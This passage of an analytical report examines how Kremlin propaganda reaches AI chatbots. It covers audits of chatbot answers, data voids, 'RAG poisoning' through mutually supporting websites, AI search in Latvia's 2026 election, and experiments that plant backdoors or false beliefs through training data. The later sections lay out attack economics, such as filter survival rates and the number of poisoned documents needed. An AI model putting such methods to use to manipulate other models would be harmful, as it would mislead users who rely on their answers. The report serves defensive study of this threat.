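In December, Greene and Shapiro (2026) gave the opposite impression in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, which described a far larger audit they had just published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per model for each question. Answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10 per cent of the time, even when the question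 came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) separately measures whether an answer reproduces arguments that match a known propaganda narrative, whether it presents the Kremlin's view without correction, and whether it cites a known propaganda outlet. No model was best on all three measures. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with it. Some models cited Pravda sites, though they cited reliable news far more often.

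| Audit | Models | Where the questions came from | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network, each phrased three ways | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, from widely debunked to very obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 2 | Data voids only | 256 | 70–71% repeated the claim; about 20% and 34% presented it as true |
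| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with the narrative |

A test from July 2026 falls between these extremes. The American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six popular chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, all of which first appeared after December 2025 began. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each story and left out the malign prompts. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes answers that NPR classed as "muddled", for example because they reached the right conclusion only after a misleading start.

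### Why the figures are so far apart

Greene and Shapiro criticize earlier audits for asking too few questions and for choosing them in opaque ways. They think the audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but the choice of questions explains much more. Size can't be the main reason because a small sample makes a result less precise but is as likely to push the figure down as up. Alyukov's team asked fewer questions than NewsGuard and got one of the lowest rates.

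An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose that 2 per cent of the questions people ask a chatbot about Ukraine fall in data voids, and that it gives a false answer to 70 per cent of these. It gets only 3 per cent of all other questions wrong. The overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of question is:

0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 3% = 1.4% + 2.94% = 4.34%

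For the same chatbot, an auditor who asks only about data voids would correctly report 70 per cent, while one who takes a fair sample of what people ask would correctly report about 4.3 per cent. If an auditor drew 45 per cent of the questions from data voids, the result would be about 33 per cent. That result matches NewsGuard's only because of the figures invented for this example, but it shows how easily the choice of questions can produce a headline figure.

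The example also shows why a low average can be misleading. Data voids account for only 2 per cent of its questions but almost a third of its false answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a rumour about a Ukrainian village is asking this kind of question, and the chatbot's ability to explain NATO well is little help to them.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of users' questions fall in data voids. A Google spokesperson told NPR that queries like the ones in its test are "rare", which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Until they do, estimates of how often users encounter Kremlin claims will rest partly on guesses about what users ask.

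Scoring makes almost as much difference. GDI's result for Claude is 70 per cent if every repetition counts, but about 20 per cent if only claims it presented as true count. A 2026 study by the think tank Demos has the same ambiguity. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About 17 per cent of the answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 per cent rebutted them. The failure rate is therefore about 17 per cent if only the first group counts as failures, and nearly half if the second group does too.

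Results also depend on which models the auditor tests and how. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to a study of chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. It told Euronews (2026) that the researchers had used a since-retired model that had been available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. Alyukov's team had tested chatbots through their ordinary websites to get the answers that ordinary users would see.

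Newer models generally resist propaganda better. On the benchmark described in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the best model released in 2024 averaged 73.1, a score that would put it in the bottom third of models released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82, largely because it did poorly on maliciously worded prompts. A chatbot's rank can therefore depend on whether the auditor plays an ordinary user or a hostile one. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found in Latvia that the language of the question also matters.

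With web search, chatbots gave more correct answers but also more false ones. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), a broader audit of news topics, found that the share of false answers rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same period, because they could now look up current events. NewsGuard sorts every answer as false, a debunk or a non-response, so its figures imply that debunks rose from 51 per cent to 65 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

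### Data voids, found and made

Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain their results better than LLM grooming does. Articles from reputable outlets usually crowd out propaganda in the search results, but when those outlets haven't written about a claim, the chatbot may use a Pravda page because it has little else. On this account, harm occurs only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

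Their evidence is that the three questions about widely debunked themes never produced a link to a Pravda site. All 34 answers with such links came from the other ten questions. Of these, 14 answers came from questions borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 from questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR he has similarly found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

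This account explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, which cited no Pravda pages. Alyukov's team thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made things up, because several gave the same false answer to the same question and none invented web addresses. The team did not test this.

Some gaps arise without propaganda, because local news is thin in many places and reporters can't reach parts of a war zone. Reliable publishers also create gaps for chatbots when they restrict access to their work. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually sit behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. A well-covered subject can therefore still be close to a data void for a chatbot.

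The account is weak because an attacker can also create a data void by inventing a topic. Newspapers don't report that made-up events didn't happen, so a new lie has almost no competition at first. Sadeghi describes an example that followed a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, who was supposedly training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before then, the name had led only to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search for the pilot would find mostly the Russian story. The chatbots of You.com and Meta both repeated that story.

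In their paper's subtitle, Alyukov and colleagues attribute such references to "information gaps, not manipulation". In the Hansen case, however, the gap was itself part of the manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially, but they doubt that the Pravda network does so. They would expect a network exploiting data voids to concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies popular and obscure stories alike.

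This is a fair point about the network's editors, if it has any, but a weak one about the wider system. If the network copies everything, it doesn't need to pick out data voids, because some of what it copies will fall into them. It also doesn't need to invent the stories, since Russian state media and other propagandists already do. *Talking points*, a study for ISD (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), describes targeting data voids as a way of grooming language models, so the two explanations are compatible. A data void is a weakness in the web that lets a claim through, and identifying one doesn't show who created it or whether anybody meant to use it.

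A made-up topic also becomes less effective once fact-checkers and ordinary news outlets have written about it, because a search then finds their work too. Wack told NPR that fact-checks may also greatly improve a model's answers when they enter its training data. Whoever publishes first has the advantage, so a propagandist has to keep inventing new topics. A rumour is most dangerous in its first days, which a slow audit may miss.

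### What the audits can't show

All of these audits measure chatbots' answers, which alone rarely show where a false claim came from. The chatbot may have just retrieved it from a web page, learned it in training, made it up or gone along with a misleading question. A link to a Pravda page suggests retrieval, but an answer without links may also draw on retrieved pages. Global Disinformation Index observed that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which left no citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

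The text of NewsGuard's report gives less reason to think that AI tools had changed internally than its headline, which described them as "infected". One chatbot based its answer about the Trump effigy on a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published. The chatbot almost certainly got such a recent article through search rather than training, so its answer is not evidence that the model's weights had changed. DFRLab also attributes the findings of NewsGuard and ASP to the retrieval layer.

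Researchers would need other evidence to show that propaganda had altered a model. They could turn off web search and check whether the model still gave the false answer, although it might have learned the claim from another source. A stronger test would compare two copies of a model, identical except that only one was trained on the propaganda. Outside auditors can't run this test on a commercial chatbot because they don't control its training data.

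Audits also can't show intent. A network that republishes everything with no thought of AI could cause a high failure rate in data voids, and a determined campaign to corrupt chatbots could cause almost no failures. A failure rate of 5, 33 or 70 per cent is therefore not evidence of whether the Pravda network writes for machines, which has to be judged from what its operators do and say.

For this reason, the disputed rates have limited bearing on classification. A coordinated campaign is still an influence operation if chatbots rarely repeat its claims, because influence operations often fail. Frequent repetition would not make it a cyber operation either, because a chatbot that summarises a bad page is working normally with bad material. The rates matter more for deciding how much effort the problem deserves, and for judging the claim that AI has made propaganda a new kind of threat. AI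 tools are sometimes an improvement on the ordinary search results they replace. In NPR's comparison, chatbots left false stories wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

GDI also tested Claude with a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false or contested claim about as often either way, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to rule out a difference. If larger tests find the same, blocking known propaganda sites will improve a chatbot's sources but do little to correct its answers, and it will be more useful for a reliable source to publish the missing information.

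## AI search in the 2026 Latvian election

Latvia elected a new parliament on 3 October 2026. There were good reasons to expect Russian interference, since the country borders Russia and has a large Russian-speaking minority. According to the Atlantic Council, Latvia has formally treated the information space as a domain of national defence since 2016. *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026), an account of the vote from the European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity, a network of social democrats, classes the election as part of a hybrid war in its title.

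The best evidence on what AI tools told voters comes from a study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) published on 17 November. The centre, in Riga, is a military organisation that NATO accredits but does not command. The researchers analysed 18,263 election-related answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google AI Overviews, the summaries shown above Google's search results. They compared answers in Latvian, Russian and English, and recorded how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

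Such sources appeared in 34.6 per cent of the Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of the English ones and 4.0 per cent of the Latvian ones. Russian answers were more than eight times as likely as Latvian ones to include them, a gap too large to be due to chance with this many answers.

"Owned or influenced" covers publishers as different as a Russian ministry, the broadcaster RT and the Pravda network, of which only the last is covert. The rates measure citations, not errors. The answers were generally factual, and an assistant might cite a Russian ministry simply to report what Russia says about Latvia. The Global Disinformation Index considers such citations acceptable if the answer identifies the source and puts its claims in context. In the Latvian study, the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. A voter could read an accurate sentence about a party's programme,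 with a link to a Russian state news agency below it, without being told who runs the agency. The figures don't show whether anyone followed such links or voted differently because of them.

### Steady exposure, little Pravda and a similar pattern in Sweden

*LLM grooming, measured* attributes the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources rather than to coordinated interference.

One reason is that exposure to hostile-state sources did not increase before the election. An operation aimed at the vote would probably have published more as polling day approached, much as new Pravda sites appeared shortly before the 2024 European Parliament elections. If the assistants had picked up the new material, the share of answers citing such sources should have risen. The steady rate is consistent with the assistants continuing to draw on the same established outlets.

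This is weaker evidence against a small operation. Suppose somebody had planted a false story about one candidate and 50 of the 18,263 answers had cited it. That is less than 0.3 per cent, which would hardly show in the average but could still matter to the candidate. A steady rate could also mean either no effort or a permanent one. In Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, says Russia's strategy of dividing society has changed little since the 1970s. He also thinks Russia's main focus has moved from Latvia to larger allies, where it can have more effect. The lack of a visible attack in Latvia that autumn should therefore do little to reassure larger countries.

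The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The 1 per cent is a share of citations, while the 34.6 per cent is a share of answers. A rough conversion assumes that each Russian-language answer with a hostile source cited only one, and that Pravda's share was the same in every language:

34.6% × 1% ≈ 0.35%

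That is about one Russian-language answer in 290. Even with three hostile citations per answer, it would be at most about one in a hundred. RT and the state news agencies would publish much the same articles if AI assistants did not exist, so their dominance is poor evidence of an attack on AI. Pravda's small share doesn't show that the network never attempted such an attack. Some chatbots had stopped citing it by May 2025, after the publicity about it, so the low figure may partly reflect successful blocking.

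The comparison with Sweden is the most persuasive part of the case. In answers about Sweden's 2026 election, the Russian-language rate was 20.9 per cent. Sweden has no Russian-speaking minority comparable in size to Latvia's, so a campaign to mislead Russian-speaking voters would achieve little there, and a campaign against Latvia wouldn't explain the Swedish result. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the assistants have a wider bias in what they retrieve in Russian.

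If the Swedish rate is a fair baseline, it accounts for about 60 per cent of the Latvian rate. The comparison is rough because questions about two elections can't be identical and Russian outlets presumably write more about Latvia than about Sweden. The researchers think Latvia's Russian-language media environment made the bias worse, and they trace that environment to Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. So the assistants may have been working normally when they retrieved material that a state produced to influence people. Much of that publishing could count as an influence operation. But it was aimed at human audiences long before people used chatbots to ask about elections, and the Latvian results don't show that its publishers were trying to change what AI models say.

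### Why the language of a question matters

An earlier ISD audit seems to contradict the Latvian result, because it found that language made little difference. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas reported on 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine. ISD asked each chatbot 15 questions, three on each of five topics, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Its researchers used new accounts and connected through countries where people speak those languages.

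Russian state-attributed sources appeared in almost 18 per cent of the answers, and many of those sources were under EU sanctions. They appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. A difference of three answers could easily be chance. But ISD did not test Russian, so its result is compatible with the Latvian one. The assistants may handle several Western European languages similarly and still do much worse in Russian. They can also use sources in a different language from the question, and the Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English.

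The wording of the questions mattered more. One neutral question was how European states support refugees, and one biased question was why NATO had started the war. In the "malicious" version, the user claimed to be a journalist and demanded sources for a fixed opinion, such as that Ukrainian refugees were plotting terrorist attacks. State-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones. The overall figure of almost a fifth averages these three equal-sized groups, so it probably overstates how often someone asking an ordinary question would see such sources.

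The chatbots also responded differently to the wording of the questions. ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many Russian sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok gave about the same number for each. Gemini sometimes refused to answer the biased and malicious questions, and cited the fewest state sources of the four.

The rate also depends on what counts as a state source. ISD followed the EU diplomatic service's categories, which cover official government channels, media that the state openly controls and channels with a concealed link to the state. Identifying concealed links takes some investigation. ISD left out pro-Russian influencers, although Grok cited their posts. In contrast, AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that FDD found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 per cent of answers about global conflicts. FDD's study covered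 several conflicts and several countries' state media, so its figure is not comparable with ISD's or StratCom's.

ISD found only two links to the Pravda network in all 300 answers, but it also found that state media can get past a filter through republication, which looks less deliberate. In reply to malicious questions in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished, and listed it alongside reliable sources. Blocking RT's own domains would not have prevented this.

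It is less clear why the results for Russian are so poor. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, which does not fit the obvious explanation, a shortage of reliable pages. The Manchester and Bern researchers found the opposite for links to Pravda, which appeared only when questions were obscure or closely matched its stories.

One possibility is that a topic well documented in Latvian can be close to a data void in Russian. The developers of TildeOpen LLM filtered Russian pages with this kind of gap in mind. If this is the cause, Latvia needs more independent journalism in Russian, or assistants that also search in Latvian and translate what they find. The other possibility is that good Russian-language pages exist but the assistants rank state media above them, perhaps because state outlets are large and other sites often link to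 them. In that case, changing the ranking would help more than publishing more journalism.

The assistants' exposure to hostile-state sources varied substantially, which suggests that their makers have some control over it. All four could search the same public web, so at least part of the variation must come from how the companies index, rank and select pages. In a much smaller test, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots. Four of the chatbots referred to Russian-funded channels or sites with Kremlin narratives. Gemini did best and Grok worst. Four questions are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, but this test also showed that they used quite different sources to answer the same questions.

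### What Demos calls "RAG poisoning"

ISD did not claim to have found an attack. Maristany de las Casas wrote that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale. Miller, Perry and Devine, however, think Russia is already carrying out what they call "RAG poisoning". In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, they use the term to mean planting or altering material online so that AI models will find it and pass on false or slanted stories. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.

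In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) distinguishes this from an attack on training data because it works on the live web "without touching the model at all". The attacker writes false material in a style that models tend to mistake for authority, with many statistics, few expressions of doubt and invented chains of sources. The attacker then posts copies on several sites that support one another, so that one source looks like many. Demos calls this "synthetic laundering". When somebody asks about the topic, the model's search finds several pages that seem to agree, and the model repeats their claims. Miller treats this as a new front in foreign information manipulation, which makes it an influence operation despite its technical name.

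Companies use similar methods to get their products into chatbots' answers. More than 50 identifiable firms work in this trade, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Miller told Euronews that hostile actors could easily use what these firms are learning, but that Demos was not accusing the firms of working for states.

Demos's test case was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded in 2021. It poses as a human rights organisation, and the United States and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and wrote prompts in English, German and French for five models. They collected 3,000 answers, which works out at four for each combination of claim, language and model. When asked about a claim that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products, OpenAI's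 GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence.

Demos counted 16.6 per cent of answers as serving the operation, including answers that endorsed the foundation's claims and answers that treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. It also counted 437 different links that the models used to cite the operation's content. These findings are good evidence that models can repeat a sanctioned organisation's inventions when someone asks about them, but much weaker evidence that the operation had adapted its pages for AI.

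Part of the disagreement is over whether a setting in the operation's web pages shows deliberate targeting. Demos audited the pages and found that 98 per cent gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing post on a personal blog, criticises Demos for treating the setting "max-snippet:-1" as a strong sign of such targeting. The setting lets search engines quote as much of a page as they like. According to the post, a standard plugin for the website software WordPress adds it automatically, and Demos's own page about the report has it too.

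The blog is right that the setting is ordinary. It also appears in the code of the Euronews article about the Demos study, the European Forum's article on the Latvian vote and the web page for ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about American election procedures. To show that the foundation was targeting AI, Demos would need to find a difference between the foundation's pages and those of ordinary sites. The writing style and the sites that support one another are better evidence of deception, but propagandists used both to persuade people before chatbots existed.

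The blog also complains that the test can't distinguish material a model retrieved from material it remembered from training. The links suggest retrieval, although a model can sometimes reproduce a web address from memory. Even clear evidence of retrieval would not prove poisoning. The researchers took their questions from the foundation's own articles, and few reliable outlets will have written about such peculiar inventions, so a search might find those articles however its operators had set up the site. (The blog's remark that NewsGuard also got 16.6 per cent, in a test about Australia, is a weaker argument. Two unrelated tests can produce the same number by chance.)

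The foundation is an influence operation because a Russian paramilitary leader set it up, it pretends to be something else and it spreads fabricated stories about Ukraine. This would be true even if it turned out to have run an ordinary WordPress site with no thought of AI. Doubts about RAG poisoning therefore call into question only the claim that it attacked AI models.

Part of the problem is also how models present disagreement. Miller complained that they treated the foundation's claims as legitimate parts of a debate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that the company's model presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. This is sensible when people really disagree about a policy, but it works badly when one of the perspectives is a made-up story about human meat. The developer has to deal with that problem regardless of who wrote the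 story.

### Exposure without a detected attack

Unlike the Latvian case, an incident in Texas involved a specific false story, a suspected foreign origin and suspicious timing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. "Influence operation" fits the Texas case well, even if the people behind the video never thought about chatbots.

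The Latvian results show no comparable act. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not report that anyone had broken into a system, and the steady rates give no sign of a burst of new material aimed at the vote. The assistants found and cited pages that were already public. Some of the publishers may well meet the EU's definition of foreign information manipulation, which requires intentional and coordinated conduct by an actor. But an assistant that omits a source's owner is not that actor, and its mistake is not evidence that anyone else intended it.

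Regulators and researchers already study this sort of problem without assuming an attack. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published research on which kinds of searches in ordinary search engines regularly returned results linked to foreign states, but did not try to determine whether any of the content broke Britain's law on foreign interference. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika on a single day ahead of the 2026 Scottish election, and treated their unreliability as a gap in regulation. Voters can get bad information from a chatbot even when no foreign state is involved, and many of the remedies are the same either way.

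Latvian officials could reasonably reply that a weakness is a security problem before anybody exploits it, which is why governments protect power grids. Sārts describes Russia as combining pressure at the border, cyberattacks and provocations to make Latvians more afraid. An assistant that gives Russian speakers unlabelled state media may help such an effort without Russia doing anything more. That is a good reason for a defence ministry to monitor AI search, but it doesn't justify calling the results an attack, which accuses someone of a particular act. It could also send investigators looking for a Russian operation when the quickest fix would be for an AI company to change how its product chooses and labels sources.

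ISD recommends that AI companies share a list of state-attributed sources and either block them or label them with their owners. Labels seem better suited to the Latvian case, since most of the answers were factual and voters may have good reasons to read an official Russian statement. Labels are not enough for the stories in the Demos study, because an answer that repeats a fabricated atrocity story and names a sanctioned organisation as its source still spreads the story unless it also explains that the story is false.

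These repairs don't require proof of what Moscow intended. They also don't discourage publishers who do intend to manipulate AI models, so it is still worth looking for such publishers. Tracking individual false claims and newly created sites would be more useful for finding them than tracking the average share of hostile citations. If a new false story spread across several apparently unrelated sites and then appeared in the assistants' answers days before a vote, that would be much better evidence of a campaign than a high but steady share of hostile citations. Investigators would still have to find out who ran the sites and whether they meant the story to reach AI models.

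## Experiments that put propaganda into training data

Audits of chatbots rarely show whether a false answer came from a page the chatbot had just retrieved or from its training. To find out what training does, researchers have to train models themselves on text they control. This is expensive, so most of their models are far smaller than commercial ones, and small models don't always behave like large ones.

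### From a comment box to a model

A web page changes a finished model only if a crawler copies the page, the developer's filters keep it, and the model learns something from it and retains it through later training. The initial training on a huge body of text, called pretraining, produces a program that can continue a piece of text. Instruction tuning then turns that program into a chatbot by training it on examples of good answers. This later stage can weaken what the model learned in pretraining.

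Graf and colleagues studied planted comments at each point on this path. The attacker in their study resembles the operator of a social media botnet, who runs many automated accounts but can reach a platform only through its public interface. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, but can test text before posting it because developers of open models publish their filtering tools. But when the researchers had an AI model revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the share that survived did not rise significantly.

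Filtering is where most of the planted text disappears. The survival rate of 5.5 per cent combines three filters. General rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages with a captured comment, a check for English kept 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1 per cent of what was left:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

These filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. Removing duplicates made no difference, presumably because the filter compared whole documents, and the same comment under two articles would not make those documents identical.

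Buying advertisements to place the text doesn't work. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. A similar technical accident kept articles from Glassbridge, the Chinese public relations network, out of Common Crawl.

The estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 texts is probably too low. By the researchers' count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with a comment system (84,429 of 372,883) accept comments from people without an account. An attacker who posted only without an account would have to try more than 800,000 pages, which software could still do. The researchers also simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, where they might have done harm, so the estimate leaves out spam defences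 that don't show in a saved page. They tested only one public set of filters, and commercial developers have their own.

### A trigger that nothing contradicts

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute conducted the study with Claude's developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden association that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

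The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

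Souly and colleagues' result suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and with one planted during further training of finished chatbots to make them comply with harmful requests. In the chatbot experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

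This result is easy to misapply to propaganda. An artificial trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model learns no competing response to it there, but a false claim about the world usually competes with other claims in the training data. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference, using the crude assumption that a model's confidence in a statement is proportional to the statement's share of the training documents on that point. The last line returns to the small town of Harle and its polling stations.

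- Gibberish after a trigger: 250 ÷ (250 + 0) = 100%
- A false capital of France, against a million pages that name Paris: 250 ÷ (250 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.025%
- A false notice about Harle, against ten true pages: 250 ÷ (250 + 10) ≈ 96%

If the developer doubles the clean data, the trigger's share stays at 100 per cent but the false capital's share halves. Harle is a data void in the training data, so a false claim about it behaves much more like a trigger. Real models do more than count, but the example shows why 250 documents might be plenty for a false claim about an obscure subject and useless for one about a famous subject.

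Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other kinds of misbehaviour show up reliably only after further training. The company adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also thinks attackers' main problem is getting their text into the dataset at all, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make the page longer.

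Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one backdoor they checked. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reported that backdoors planted in pretraining had survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

The backdoor study and the comment study are also less comparable than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests. A poisoned document in the backdoor study averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text, and much of it was gibberish. The comments that Graf and colleagues followed through the filters were ordinary questions and answers of about 37 words. So 250 comments contain a small fraction of the text in 250 poisoned documents, and nobody has shown that so few comments would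 plant a backdoor.

Gibberish is also easier to remove. Some developers now have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' test, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting preserves meaning, which is the harmful part of propaganda.

### A belief that other documents contradict

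For evidence on beliefs, the most direct test is in Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*. They took existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. In a set share of the text, a plausible false answer replaced the true one. With a tenth of the text false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. With half of it false, the rate was 27 to 33 per cent, and with nine tenths or more it exceeded 55 per cent. (The abstract gives the 55 per cent figure for everything from half upwards, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

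The share of false text clearly mattered here, as the crude model predicts. But the extra training text consisted only of true and false versions of these 52 facts. A propagandist would find it very hard to make half of everything a model reads about a subject false, at least for a well-covered subject. Concrete and widely known facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which goes against the crude model. Having many true documents in the original training data therefore did not protect a fact once the new text contradicted it. This is probably a bigger concern for developers who regularly update a model on new web pages than for those who train once.

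Graf and colleagues tested for a milder bias, a preference for one of two similar companies. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, adding short texts to the training data that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with one pair of companies per model. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the averages over the three pairs for the smallest and largest models, at the lowest and highest doses of planted text.

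| Model size and stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The effect is clear after pretraining. At the lowest dose, the larger model shifted more, perhaps because it was trained on twenty times as much text and therefore twenty times as much planted text. That would fit the finding by Souly and colleagues that the absolute number of planted documents matters. It would also make sense because no large body of fact contradicts the opinion that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. Models trained without the planted text had almost no preference between the two, so the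 attacker had little to overcome.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the largest about 14 per cent. The two or three points left in the largest model are too few to mean much, because the score rests on 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. Planted text without question-and-answer labels, which would be hardest for a filter to spot, left no effect in the largest model. If the trend continues, this kind of poisoning would do little to a commercial chatbot. It may not continue, because the largest model tested was far smaller than commercial ones and the researchers tried only one recipe for instruction tuning.

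The doses were also larger than they look. The largest model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly ten thousand comments of the length used in the filtering test. At a survival rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many comments into the data. A patient state could perhaps do this, but it would be a lot of work for a small effect that instruction tuning mostly undoes.

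Safety researchers sometimes give models false beliefs on purpose, for example to see how a model behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to believe one false fact at a time, using 10,000 generated documents for each. That number was a choice of method and not a measured minimum, but it is forty times the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor. They also trained models that were already finished, so no later training data diluted the documents.

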